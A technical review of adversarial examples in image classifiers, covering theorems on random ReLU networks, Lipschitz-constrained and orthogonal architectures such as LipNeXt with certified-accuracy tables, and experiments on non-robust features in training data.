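The simplest case is a linear score f(x) = w·x with d inputs and random weights of variance 1/d. Let x have norm √d, so that a typical entry has size 1. Across random draws of the weights, the score has standard deviation 1, and its gradient, w, has norm about 1. Moving x a distance of 1 along or against the gradient therefore changes the score by about 1. The score lies between −1 and 1 in 68% of draws, and in those draws a step of length 1 in the right direction flips its sign. A step of length 2 is enough in 95% of draws.

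For d = 3,072, the input's norm is 55.4, so these steps are only 1.8% and 3.6% as long as the input.

The attack works because the score is small. A random w is almost perpendicular to x, so most of x contributes nothing to the score. If w pointed in the same direction as x, the score would be about 55, and the attacker would have to cancel the whole input to reach zero.

This calculation also applies to ReLU networks of any depth without biases. Such a network satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that the gradient points in a uniformly random direction. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ would bring the score to zero. This length has the same distribution as in the linear case, regardless of the number of layers or the scale of their weights.

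### The theorems and their conditions

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed input x, an attacker who follows the gradient continuously will almost certainly flip the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the input dimension. They show that the norm of the gradient stays above some constant everywhere within that distance. A positive output therefore keeps falling at a minimum rate, and it starts too close to zero to stay positive. The non-vanishing gradients that are desirable for training also ensure that this attack succeeds.

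Later results removed most of the restrictions on width. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example when the network has a single hidden layer. Bartlett and colleagues extended this result to deeper ReLU networks, and Montanari and Wu extended it to any widths that grow with d and to a broad class of activation functions.

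| Result | Hidden layers | Width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Less than exponential in d | Smooth |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Between about d log² d and exp(d^0.24) | ReLU |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU |
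| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed number | Any, provided every width grows | Continuous, with at most polynomial growth of the slope |

For activations other than ReLU, the norm of the input matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of the activation max(0, t − 1). If the input's norm is far below √d, every hidden unit receives a value well under 1 and outputs zero, so a small perturbation has no effect.

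The theorems describe what happens as d grows, and their explicit conditions can be extreme. For two hidden layers, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed the 480th power of a multiple of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and no real network comes close to meeting this condition. Experiments suggest that the effect begins at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped all 10,000 samples once d and the width exceeded 50. Deeper networks reached 100% only at larger sizes. At d = 50, the search allowed steps longer than the input, whose norm is about 7, so the success rate alone is weak evidence that small perturbations are enough. The average step needed is better evidence, because it stayed about the same as d increased, while the input's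 norm grew as √d.

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that convolutional networks have the same weakness. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width. For odd activations such as tanh, only the first layer has to be convolutional. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, which implies that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that contains a sizable fraction of them.

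### Why the gradient stays accurate

A single gradient step succeeds only if the gradient stays close to its value at x throughout the step. If it changes by at most a fraction q of its norm at x, the actual change in the score differs from the predicted change by at most the same fraction. The attack therefore works only if q is well below 1.

Bubeck and colleagues show that, with a smooth activation, the gradient changes by about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 3,072, that is about 2% over a step of length 1. The change is small because the step hardly alters each hidden unit's input.

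With ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but a small step switches few units. A step of length 1 perpendicular to an input of norm 55.4 turns the input by about one degree. The probability that a random first-layer unit switches is that angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 0.6%. In a wide network with one hidden layer, these switches change the gradient by about a tenth of its norm.

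That estimate assumes a direction chosen independently of the weights, whereas an attacker's direction depends on them. Bartlett and colleagues therefore bound the change for all nearby points at once. They write the gradient as a product of the weight matrices and diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record which units are on. The difference between two gradients is then a sum with one term per hidden layer, each containing the change in that layer's on–off pattern. A term is small if few units in its layer switch and the rest of the product gives those units little weight.

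The proof establishes the bounds at every point near x by first showing that they hold on a fine grid, then extending them to the points in between. The number of grid points needed grows exponentially with dimension, so the proof uses a grid in the narrowest layer reached so far, where the neighbourhood of x has the fewest dimensions.

This proof uses input stability. Bartlett and colleagues first show that the features of nearby inputs stay reasonably close through all the layers, then use this to show that few units switch. In these networks, input stability therefore helps to prove that adversarial examples exist, although it was supposed to protect against them.

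Montanari and Wu need the function to be nearly linear only along the line on which the attacker moves the input. The score and its gradient at x depend on the weight matrices only through a few products. Once these products are fixed, the rest of each matrix is still random and independent of them. Montanari and Wu can therefore work out the score after the attacker's step without a grid, and so without an upper limit on width.

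### Linearity as an explanation

These results support Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly in many dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of this explanation. Near-linearity also explains why a single gradient is enough to find the perturbation.

Linearity also lets the attacker reuse a perturbation. For a random ReLU network with one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues point out that one fixed combination of the hidden units' weights could replace the gradient at every input. Only the sign of the step depends on the input's label. About half the hidden units are active at any input, so the fixed direction overlaps strongly with each gradient. The step needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

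But near-linearity alone doesn't make a network vulnerable. The linear score with w parallel to x is just as linear as the random one, yet flipping its sign takes a perturbation as long as the input. The account also fits random networks better than trained ones, which, as noted earlier, were more non-linear in adversarial directions than in random directions.

Smoothness helps the attacker in a random network, because the gradient computed at the input remains accurate all the way to the decision boundary. In SONet, the adaptive solver made gradients misleading. Smoothness also keeps the gain at the boundary about the same as at the input, so the attack succeeds without the ridge of high gain that Storm and colleagues found in narrow trained networks.

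### When a random network becomes too deep

All these theorems fix the depth while the widths grow, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that some limit on depth is necessary. A random ReLU network with at least d³ hidden layers of equal and very large width almost always gives nearly the same score to every input of a given norm, because each layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after the first wide layer and only about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers.

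Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives every input the same label. Haber and Ruthotto rejected strong decay for much the same reason. The theorem also concerns depths far greater than those used in practice, since d³ is about 29 billion for d = 3,072.

Montanari and Wu add that depth cannot protect a network that assigns each label to a substantial fraction of the inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, because most inputs lie close to the boundary of any such classifier. However, the network's score varies less smoothly as depth increases, so a single gradient step may no longer reach the boundary.

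### From random to trained weights

Random networks show that moderate features and gradients are not sufficient for robustness, but this doesn't imply that a trained network with the same gain is vulnerable. By the margin inequality, a score of about 1 and a gain of about 1 can guarantee robustness only within a radius of about 1, which is tiny compared with an input norm of 55. Training can increase the margin without increasing the gain. For example, suppose two classes lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance 5, and a linear classifier's weight vector w is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The gain is still 1, but the margin and the length of the shortest successful perturbation are both 5.

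Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks with two to eight layers, trained to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled every image to a norm of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of "a few units" (a distance of 3, for example, would be about 11% of the norm). The trained networks were vulnerable too, but this doesn't show that the cause was the same as in networks with random weights.

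Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove a result for networks that training changes only slightly. In lazy training, the network is so wide that it can fit the data while each hidden unit's weights stay close to their random starting values. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units, where no unit's weight vector moves by more than C/√m for some constant C. The score is a sum over the units divided by √m, so for an input of norm 1, training can shift it by at most

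m · (C/√m) / √m = C.

In this scaling, the gradient norm is of order √d, so a single gradient step of order 1/√d can still undo any margin that training has added. The theorem requires m to lie between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), and C to stay fixed as d grows.

The result holds for every set of weights in this range, so it applies to any training method that keeps the weights there, including adversarial training. For any distribution of inputs on the sphere, it implies a robust accuracy of at most 10%, with high probability over the starting weights. These networks can still generalise well to clean data. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values. Larger changes during training may therefore remove some of the weakness that comes from random weights.

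*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) distinguishes three possible sources of vulnerability in a trained network: its initial weights, the training algorithm and the data. Lazy training preserves almost all of the initial weights' influence, but networks that learn new features may be vulnerable for other reasons.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies settings in which gradient flow trains a ReLU network with one hidden layer to a non-robust solution, even though a robust network could classify the same training data correctly. The cause is a well-known tendency of gradient methods to maximise the margin relative to the size of the weights, rather than the distance between the inputs and the decision boundary. A network can therefore have the largest possible margin relative to its weights and still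 be easy to attack. According to Montanari and Wu, the result applies to training sets of at most about √d examples. For d = 3,072 that is only 55 images, so the result does not settle whether the same tendency explains the vulnerability of networks trained on tens of thousands.

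## Networks whose layers cannot expand distances

Random networks have moderate gain, but their scores are so small that a tiny perturbation can change the label. Their margins are too small relative to the Lipschitz constant L for the margin inequality to guarantee robustness. Several research groups have therefore built networks whose L is at most 1 by design and trained them to have large margins. These networks are the strongest evidence that stable propagation can make a classifier robust, because their robustness is proved rather than inferred from failed attacks.

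If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. The guarantee therefore covers every layer from the pixels to the scores, whereas SODEF and SONet's front block left other layers without a guarantee.

### Parseval networks

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) bounds how much an attack can increase the training loss. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ε changes its scores by at most Lε and its cross-entropy loss by at most √2 Lε. The average loss under the worst perturbations is therefore at most the ordinary average loss plus √2 Lε, which can grow exponentially with depth.

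A weight matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most its largest singular value. Parseval networks keep all singular values close to 1 by keeping the rows of each matrix nearly orthonormal, which means perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Limiting only the length of the rows to 1 would not be enough, because a matrix whose two rows are both (1, 0) turns the vector (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is √2 times as long.

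After each ordinary training step, Cisse and colleagues replace W by

(1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where β is a small positive number. This turns a singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.2 falls to 1.15 and a value of 0.8 rises to 0.83.

Residual layers need another change because adding a correction to the features can double distances, even if the correction itself doesn't expand them. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the features and the correction, with learned nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

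Cisse and colleagues report that their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. The researchers could not certify that resistance because the rows of the weight matrices were only approximately orthonormal and only ordinary weight decay limited the last layer. Meunier and colleagues point out that methods of this kind leave the trained network's Lipschitz constant either unknown or too large to be useful.

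### Rotations that preserve distances exactly

Later designs use exactly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the features and preserve every distance. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value is simpler, but it can make the other singular values tiny, and the gradients then vanish over many layers.

Meunier and colleagues show that two kinds of orthogonal layer follow from the dynamical picture. Both solve the equation dy/dt = Ay, where A is antisymmetric, more accurately than Euler's method does. The midpoint method applies A to the average of the old features y and the new features y′:

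y′ = y + A(y + y′)/2.

Solving for y′ gives

y′ = (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2) y.

For a rotation at speed ω, the two factors scale lengths by √(1 + ω²/4) and its reciprocal, so lengths stay the same. The matrix in this formula is the Cayley transform of A/2, and networks with Cayley layers use it directly. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) instead use the equation's exact solution, the matrix exponential of A, and approximate it with a finite number of terms.

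Both methods remove the expansion that Euler's method adds to Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric layers, but only for linear equations. Meunier and colleagues prove that a function whose Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere must be linear. An equation containing an activation function therefore can't preserve all distances, which is why the perturbation in the earlier example with changing slopes could keep doubling. Orthogonal networks apply the activation as a separate step that cannot expand distances.

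### The convex potential layer

Meunier and colleagues also designed a layer with the activation inside the equation. Its features move downhill on a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and two points moving downhill on such a function never get farther apart.

The function is a sum of terms φ(wᵢ·z + bᵢ), where z is the vector of features, wᵢ is a row of the weight matrix W, and φ is a convex function whose slope is the activation σ. The gradient of this sum is Wᵀσ(Wz + b). A downhill step of size h therefore changes the features to

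z − h Wᵀσ(Wz + b), with h = 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. Zhang and Schaeffer's symmetric layer has the same form with h = 1, and it expands no distances if ‖W‖ is at most √2. They only encouraged small weights, whereas dividing by ‖W‖² ensures that the condition always holds.

To see why the layer cannot expand distances, let d be the difference between two inputs to the layer and s the difference between the two outputs of σ. The squared distance after the layer is

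‖d‖² − 2h s·(Wd) + h²‖Wᵀs‖².

Suppose σ never decreases and its slope is never above 1. Each entry of s then has the same sign as the matching entry of Wd and is no larger, so s·(Wd) is at least ‖s‖². The last term is at most h²‖W‖²‖s‖². The squared distance is therefore at most

‖d‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖s‖²,

which does not exceed ‖d‖² as long as h is at most 2/‖W‖². ReLU and tanh meet the conditions on σ. GELU, a common activation in transformers, does not, because it decreases for inputs below about −0.75.

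A single feature with W = 1, b = 0 and ReLU shows why the largest permitted step, h = 2, is useful. With h = 2, the layer computes z − 2 max(0, z) = −|z|. This folds the line at zero and preserves the distance between any two points on the same side. With h = 1, the layer sends all positive inputs to zero and erases their differences. With h = 3, it sends each positive z to −2z, which doubles the distances between positive inputs.

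The guarantee depends on an accurate value of ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues compute it by power iteration, which repeatedly applies W and Wᵀ to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. They run one iteration per training step and 100 per layer before certifying. Power iteration approaches ‖W‖ from below, so stopping too early would make h too large.

Their largest network classified 78.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 64.4% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 33.0% at 108/255 (about 0.42). A network with Cayley layers reached 74.6%, 61.4% and 32.1% on the same three measures.

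The true robustness of these networks may be higher than their certificates show. Meunier and colleagues' smallest convex potential network and a ten-layer SOC network had nearly the same certified accuracy at 36/255 (62.3% and 62.0%). But under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 0.8, the convex potential network's accuracy was more than ten points higher. They suggest that its layers shrink some distances, so its actual L is below 1 and the certificates understate its robustness. Ten steps make a fairly weak attack, though, so the true difference between the two networks could be smaller.

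One of their experiments removed the constraint by fixing h at 1 instead of dividing by ‖W‖², so the layers could expand distances. Accuracy on clean images rose to 85.1%, but accuracy under PGD at 36/255 was only 61.5%, below the *proven* accuracy of at least 62.3% for the constrained networks at the same radius. The comparison is rough because the networks may differ in size, but it is close to the test needed to evaluate the explanatory claim.

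### Why the bound alone proves little

Dividing every score by ten also divides L and every margin by ten, so the certified radius and the labels stay the same.

Any ordinary network can be given a Lipschitz constant of 1 or less by dividing its scores by an upper bound on that constant. Dividing AlexNet's scores by 800,000 lowers Szegedy and colleagues' bound to about 1 but does not remove any adversarial examples. A margin of 10 shrinks to 0.0000125, so the guaranteed radius stays at about 0.000009.

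In a plain ReLU network, we can spread the division over the layers by dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value and rescaling the biases to match. No layer can then expand distances, but the network still gives every image the same label. So every plain ReLU network, however vulnerable, has a version that assigns the same labels using only non-expansive layers. This is a serious problem for the claim that non-expansive layers explain robustness. The explanation has to include the size of the margins that remain once L is fixed.

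Margins also explain why designers prefer layers that preserve distances over layers that shrink them. Brau and colleagues consider a two-class network with a single score F that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then |F(x)| is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary, so it can serve as a robustness certificate. The certificate is best when |F(x)| equals this distance, which requires a gain of exactly 1 at almost every input. If the gain is lower, the certificate underestimates the distance.

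### How the loss sets the margins

An ordinary network can reduce its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights, which raises the scores of images it already classifies correctly without moving the decision boundary. A network with L fixed at 1 can't do this. It can increase its margins only by using more of the permitted gain or by moving the boundary away from the images. Which images gain larger margins depends on the loss function.

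Many losses divide the scores by a temperature τ before computing probabilities. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is then

log(1 + e^(−m/τ)),

and its pull on the margin is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(m/τ)). Compare an image that the network classifies correctly with a margin of 0.25 and one that it misclassifies with a margin of −0.25. At τ = 0.05, the misclassified image has 148 times as much influence as the correct one. At τ = 1, it has only 1.28 times as much.

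A low temperature therefore makes training concentrate on errors and leave small margins elsewhere, which favours accuracy on clean images. At a high temperature, all images count almost equally, so training may leave a difficult image misclassified to increase the margins of several easy ones. This favours certified accuracy at large radii. In an ordinary network, the temperature matters less because the weights can grow or shrink to compensate.

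Meunier and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the margin required by the loss. Networks trained to reach a larger margin were less accurate on clean images, but their certified accuracy fell more slowly as the radius grew. The layers and the bound on L were the same throughout, so the difference came from the loss alone.

### Larger networks with LipNeXt

Until recently, networks of this kind were small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. The main competing methods were LiResNet and BRONet. LiResNet estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block by power iteration and penalises the product of these constants during training. BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions with Fourier transforms, which need slow arithmetic with complex numbers.

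LipNeXt has no convolutions. Its features form a grid of positions, with a list of channels at each one. A block first adds a learned value to each position so that the network can tell positions apart. It then multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of them by one position, and undoes the multiplication with Rᵀ. Only the shift moves information between neighbouring positions. The block then multiplies the channels by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. All these steps preserve distances except the last, which can reduce them but not expand them. At the end of the network, LipNeXt replaces each channel with its Euclidean norm over all positions, which cannot expand distances either.

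Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the input and may flip its sign. The printed proof skips a step, and the theorem fails for very small grids. On a 3-by-3 grid, a filter with one row (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and zeros elsewhere also preserves distances. For a 3-by-3 filter, the theorem holds on grids at least five positions wide and high.

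Removing the shift lowered a LipNeXt network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%. The standard version shifts a quarter of the channels, and shifting all of them lowered accuracy to 79.0%.

The other innovation is to store the orthogonal matrix itself during training and update it by multiplying it by a small rotation, exp(A), where A is antisymmetric. Cayley and SOC layers instead convert an unrestricted matrix into an orthogonal one, which takes a lot of computation. For the smallest updates, Hu and colleagues replace exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. This approximation lengthens vectors by less than one part in five million per update. To stop these errors from building up, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

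Training uses bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. This makes large networks practical to train, but a strict certificate would also have to account for rounding errors.

The table compares networks on CIFAR-10, without extra training data. AOL is an earlier network with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
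|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

The smaller LipNeXt and BRONet are the fairest comparison because they are about the same size. They are equally accurate on clean images, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at the smaller radius and 3.4 points higher at the larger. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 but is 13 points less accurate on clean images than the larger LipNeXt.

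Making LipNeXt larger improved accuracy on clean images but reduced certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When they added images from a generative model to the training data, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The best rival trained on such images used BRONet's layers and reached 87.2%, 78.3% and 54.5%. The gain from the larger network was again greatest on clean images.

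On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
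| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The eight-point improvement at radius 1 is measured against a LiResNet with about a fortieth of the parameters. At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by half a point when BRONet uses them. Size therefore accounts for much of the improvement, although the design deserves credit for making training at this size possible. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the larger LipNeXt takes 17.8 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 10.5 minutes for the far smaller BRONet.

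The two halves of the table also show that the same architecture loses 16 points of clean accuracy when Hu and colleagues train it for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255.

In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, width helped more than depth. With 32 layers, raising the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels increased certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers increased it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

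The same kind of guarantee extends to tasks with many outputs. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certified networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The total length of the change that a perturbation can cause in all the pixels' scores is limited, which limits how many labels it can change at once. If every pixel has a certified radius of 0.1, a perturbation of length 1 can change at most 1²/0.1² = 100 labels. When the radii differ, the worst-case attack changes the least robust pixels first. Massena and colleagues compute this limit in under 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

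### Certified accuracy and adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, does not prove that the network is robust. The attack used in training may miss the worst perturbation, as Brau and colleagues note, so training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Published results for adversarial training often use a different norm from the LipNeXt results, which makes the two hard to compare.

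The usual limit for CIFAR-10 attacks is 8/255 per pixel value. If all 3,072 values change by that amount, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

This is about 12 times the radius of 36/255 and four times the radius of 108/255. If every value changes by the same amount, a Euclidean certificate of 36/255 covers changes of only up to 0.65/255 per value, and one of 108/255 only up to 1.95/255. But a Euclidean limit of 36/255 also lets an attacker change a single value by 36/255, which exceeds the per-value limit of 8/255. An accuracy of 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 therefore can't be ranked against one of 54% at a per-value limit of 8/255.

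Whether a layer expands distances depends on the norm. An orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length, but it can turn a change of 0.01 in each of 3,072 values into a change of 0.55 in a single value, which makes the maximum norm 55 times larger. Cisse and colleagues noted that robustness in the maximum norm would require limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each row instead, but they tested only the Euclidean version.

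Kang and colleagues' TRADES network had 59.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with Euclidean perturbations of up to 0.5. The largest LipNeXt for CIFAR-10 has a proven accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 and is more accurate on clean images. The comparison is rough because the radii and training methods differ, and because the first figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy while the second is a lower bound. Still, the network with a proof does about as well as the one without at these radii.

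At larger perturbations, the proven guarantees do not match the accuracy measured under attack. The TRADES network still had 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack when each value could change by up to 8/255. Proving a comparable result for LipNeXt by converting norms would require certificates with a radius of 1.74, four times the largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

Robustness can also be proved without stable layers. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The vote shares change only gradually as the image changes, so a clear majority guarantees that the label stays the same within some radius of the image, even if the classifier's layers are unstable. The guarantee holds only with high probability and requires running the classifier thousands of times per image. According to *Adversarial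 Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading methods for certifying Euclidean robustness, and smoothing certificates converted to the maximum norm also give the best results for that norm.

### Neural ODEs with limited growth

Limiting the logarithmic norm of a neural ODE's Jacobian to δ serves the same purpose as using non-expansive layers, because distances can then grow by at most a factor of e^δ by time 1. De Marinis and Guglielmi choose a moderate positive δ because full contraction can reduce accuracy too much. They first train a network normally, then make the smallest change to the ODE's weight matrix that meets the limit. They fix that matrix, hold the norms of the earlier layers at their trained values, set the norm of the final layer to 1, and retrain the remaining weights.

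For comparison, they also tested a block that follows dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), which cannot expand distances. The table gives accuracies on clean images and under the one-step gradient attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.06 on MNIST and 0.006 on CIFAR-10.

| Neural ODE block | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 97.7% | 49.5% | 74.6% | 32.1% |
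| Limited growth | 97.7% | 83.7% | 76.2% | 47.3% |
| Non-expansive | 90.2% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 41.0% |

Limited growth protected the network better than strict non-expansion on both datasets. Non-expansion reduced clean accuracy by 7.5 points on MNIST and by about 5 on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, but by only 1 on SVHN and not at all on CIFAR-10. The accuracy lost by enforcing stability therefore depends on the data and the rest of the network. All the CIFAR-10 networks were inaccurate to begin with, which may have hidden a loss that a more accurate network would show.

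The non-expansive block did much better here than in the earlier test by Guglielmi and colleagues, where a classifier with the same printed equation was no more robust than the unconstrained one. The later result is what the theory predicts, but neither result is strong evidence. The attack takes only one step, and the limit of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 is about 1.5/255. De Marinis and Guglielmi also chose δ separately for each attack size, so the clean and attacked figures for limited growth may come from different networks. The limit on the final layer may also have helped, because it prevents the network from reducing its loss just by enlarging its scores. Multiplying e^δ by the norms of the other layers gives a bound on L, so the robustness of these networks could also have been certified, which would not depend on the choice of attack.

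A network can also include layers that expand distances if other layers compensate. *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, by Murari and Sherry, describes work with Celledoni and others that combines expansive and contractive layers in one network. If one layer multiplies distances by at most 1.5 and the next by at most 2/3, the pair cannot expand them. These mixed networks could represent more functions than purely contractive ones and were about as robust on CIFAR-10. Murari and Sherry still list the gap in clean accuracy between robust and unconstrained networks as an open problem.

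## Explanations that locate the cause in data, training or capacity

Limiting the gain of every layer can make a network provably robust, but this does not explain why ordinary training produces networks whose margins are so small relative to their gain. Several explanations locate the cause outside the layers, and the best known starts with the training data.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

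Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. A pattern here is any function f that turns an image x into a number. They call it a feature, but it need not belong to any layer. If the labels y are +1 and −1, a pattern is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust when that average stays positive after an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network from using useful patterns that are not robust.

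A small example shows how this leads to high gain. Suppose an input has two numbers, a and b. Their averages are 1 and 0.1 in the positive class and −1 and −0.1 in the negative class. Each has independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for a and 0.05 for b. The sign of a gives the correct class 84.1% of the time, and the sign of b 97.7% of the time, because b has less noise relative to its average. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, so it uses the sign of a + 40b and is right 98.7% of the time. But an attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.2 reduces that classifier's accuracy to 9%, while a classifier that uses only a is still right 78.8% of the time.

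This classifier has a gain of 40 because relying on b helps it classify the data. It has a single linear layer, so unstable propagation can't be the cause. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a Gaussian model of this kind and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance, which weights all directions equally, and the one that matters for predicting the class.

Their first experiment on real images tried to remove the non-robust patterns from the training data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from another, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave almost the same output as it did for the original. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. The starting image had no connection with this label, so only the patterns used by the robust network should have predicted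 it. As a control, they rebuilt the images in the same way with an ordinary network. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on each set and tested on normal images, with and without an attack of limited Euclidean length.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Attack, 0.25 | Attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
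| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. Longer attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a different attack loss lowered accuracy by at most two points, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain the gain. Ilyas and colleagues obtained the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the images.

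This is evidence against the idea that an ordinary architecture makes a network vulnerable regardless of its training data. Propagation may still play a role, because training on the rebuilt images also led to different weights, which may amplify perturbations less. In that case, the data would have caused the more stable propagation. The images may also have passed on other properties of the robust network, since the procedure resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

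### Learning from mislabelled images

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust patterns alone. They chose a target class for each training image, used PGD to change the image by a length of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network would predict the target, and then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

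When they chose the targets at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing. When they instead set each image's target to the class after its own, accuracy was 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, where the perturbations could have length 3, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

Because the targets were random, the visible content of an image did not predict its new label, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. What it learned also worked on normal images, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the class there too. Ilyas and colleagues infer that ordinary networks are sensitive to these patterns because the patterns help them classify images.

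Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, notes that the perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust patterns. He estimates that these traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. The version with a fixed shift is less open to this objection, because the strong robust patterns in each image point to the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would do very badly on the normal test images.

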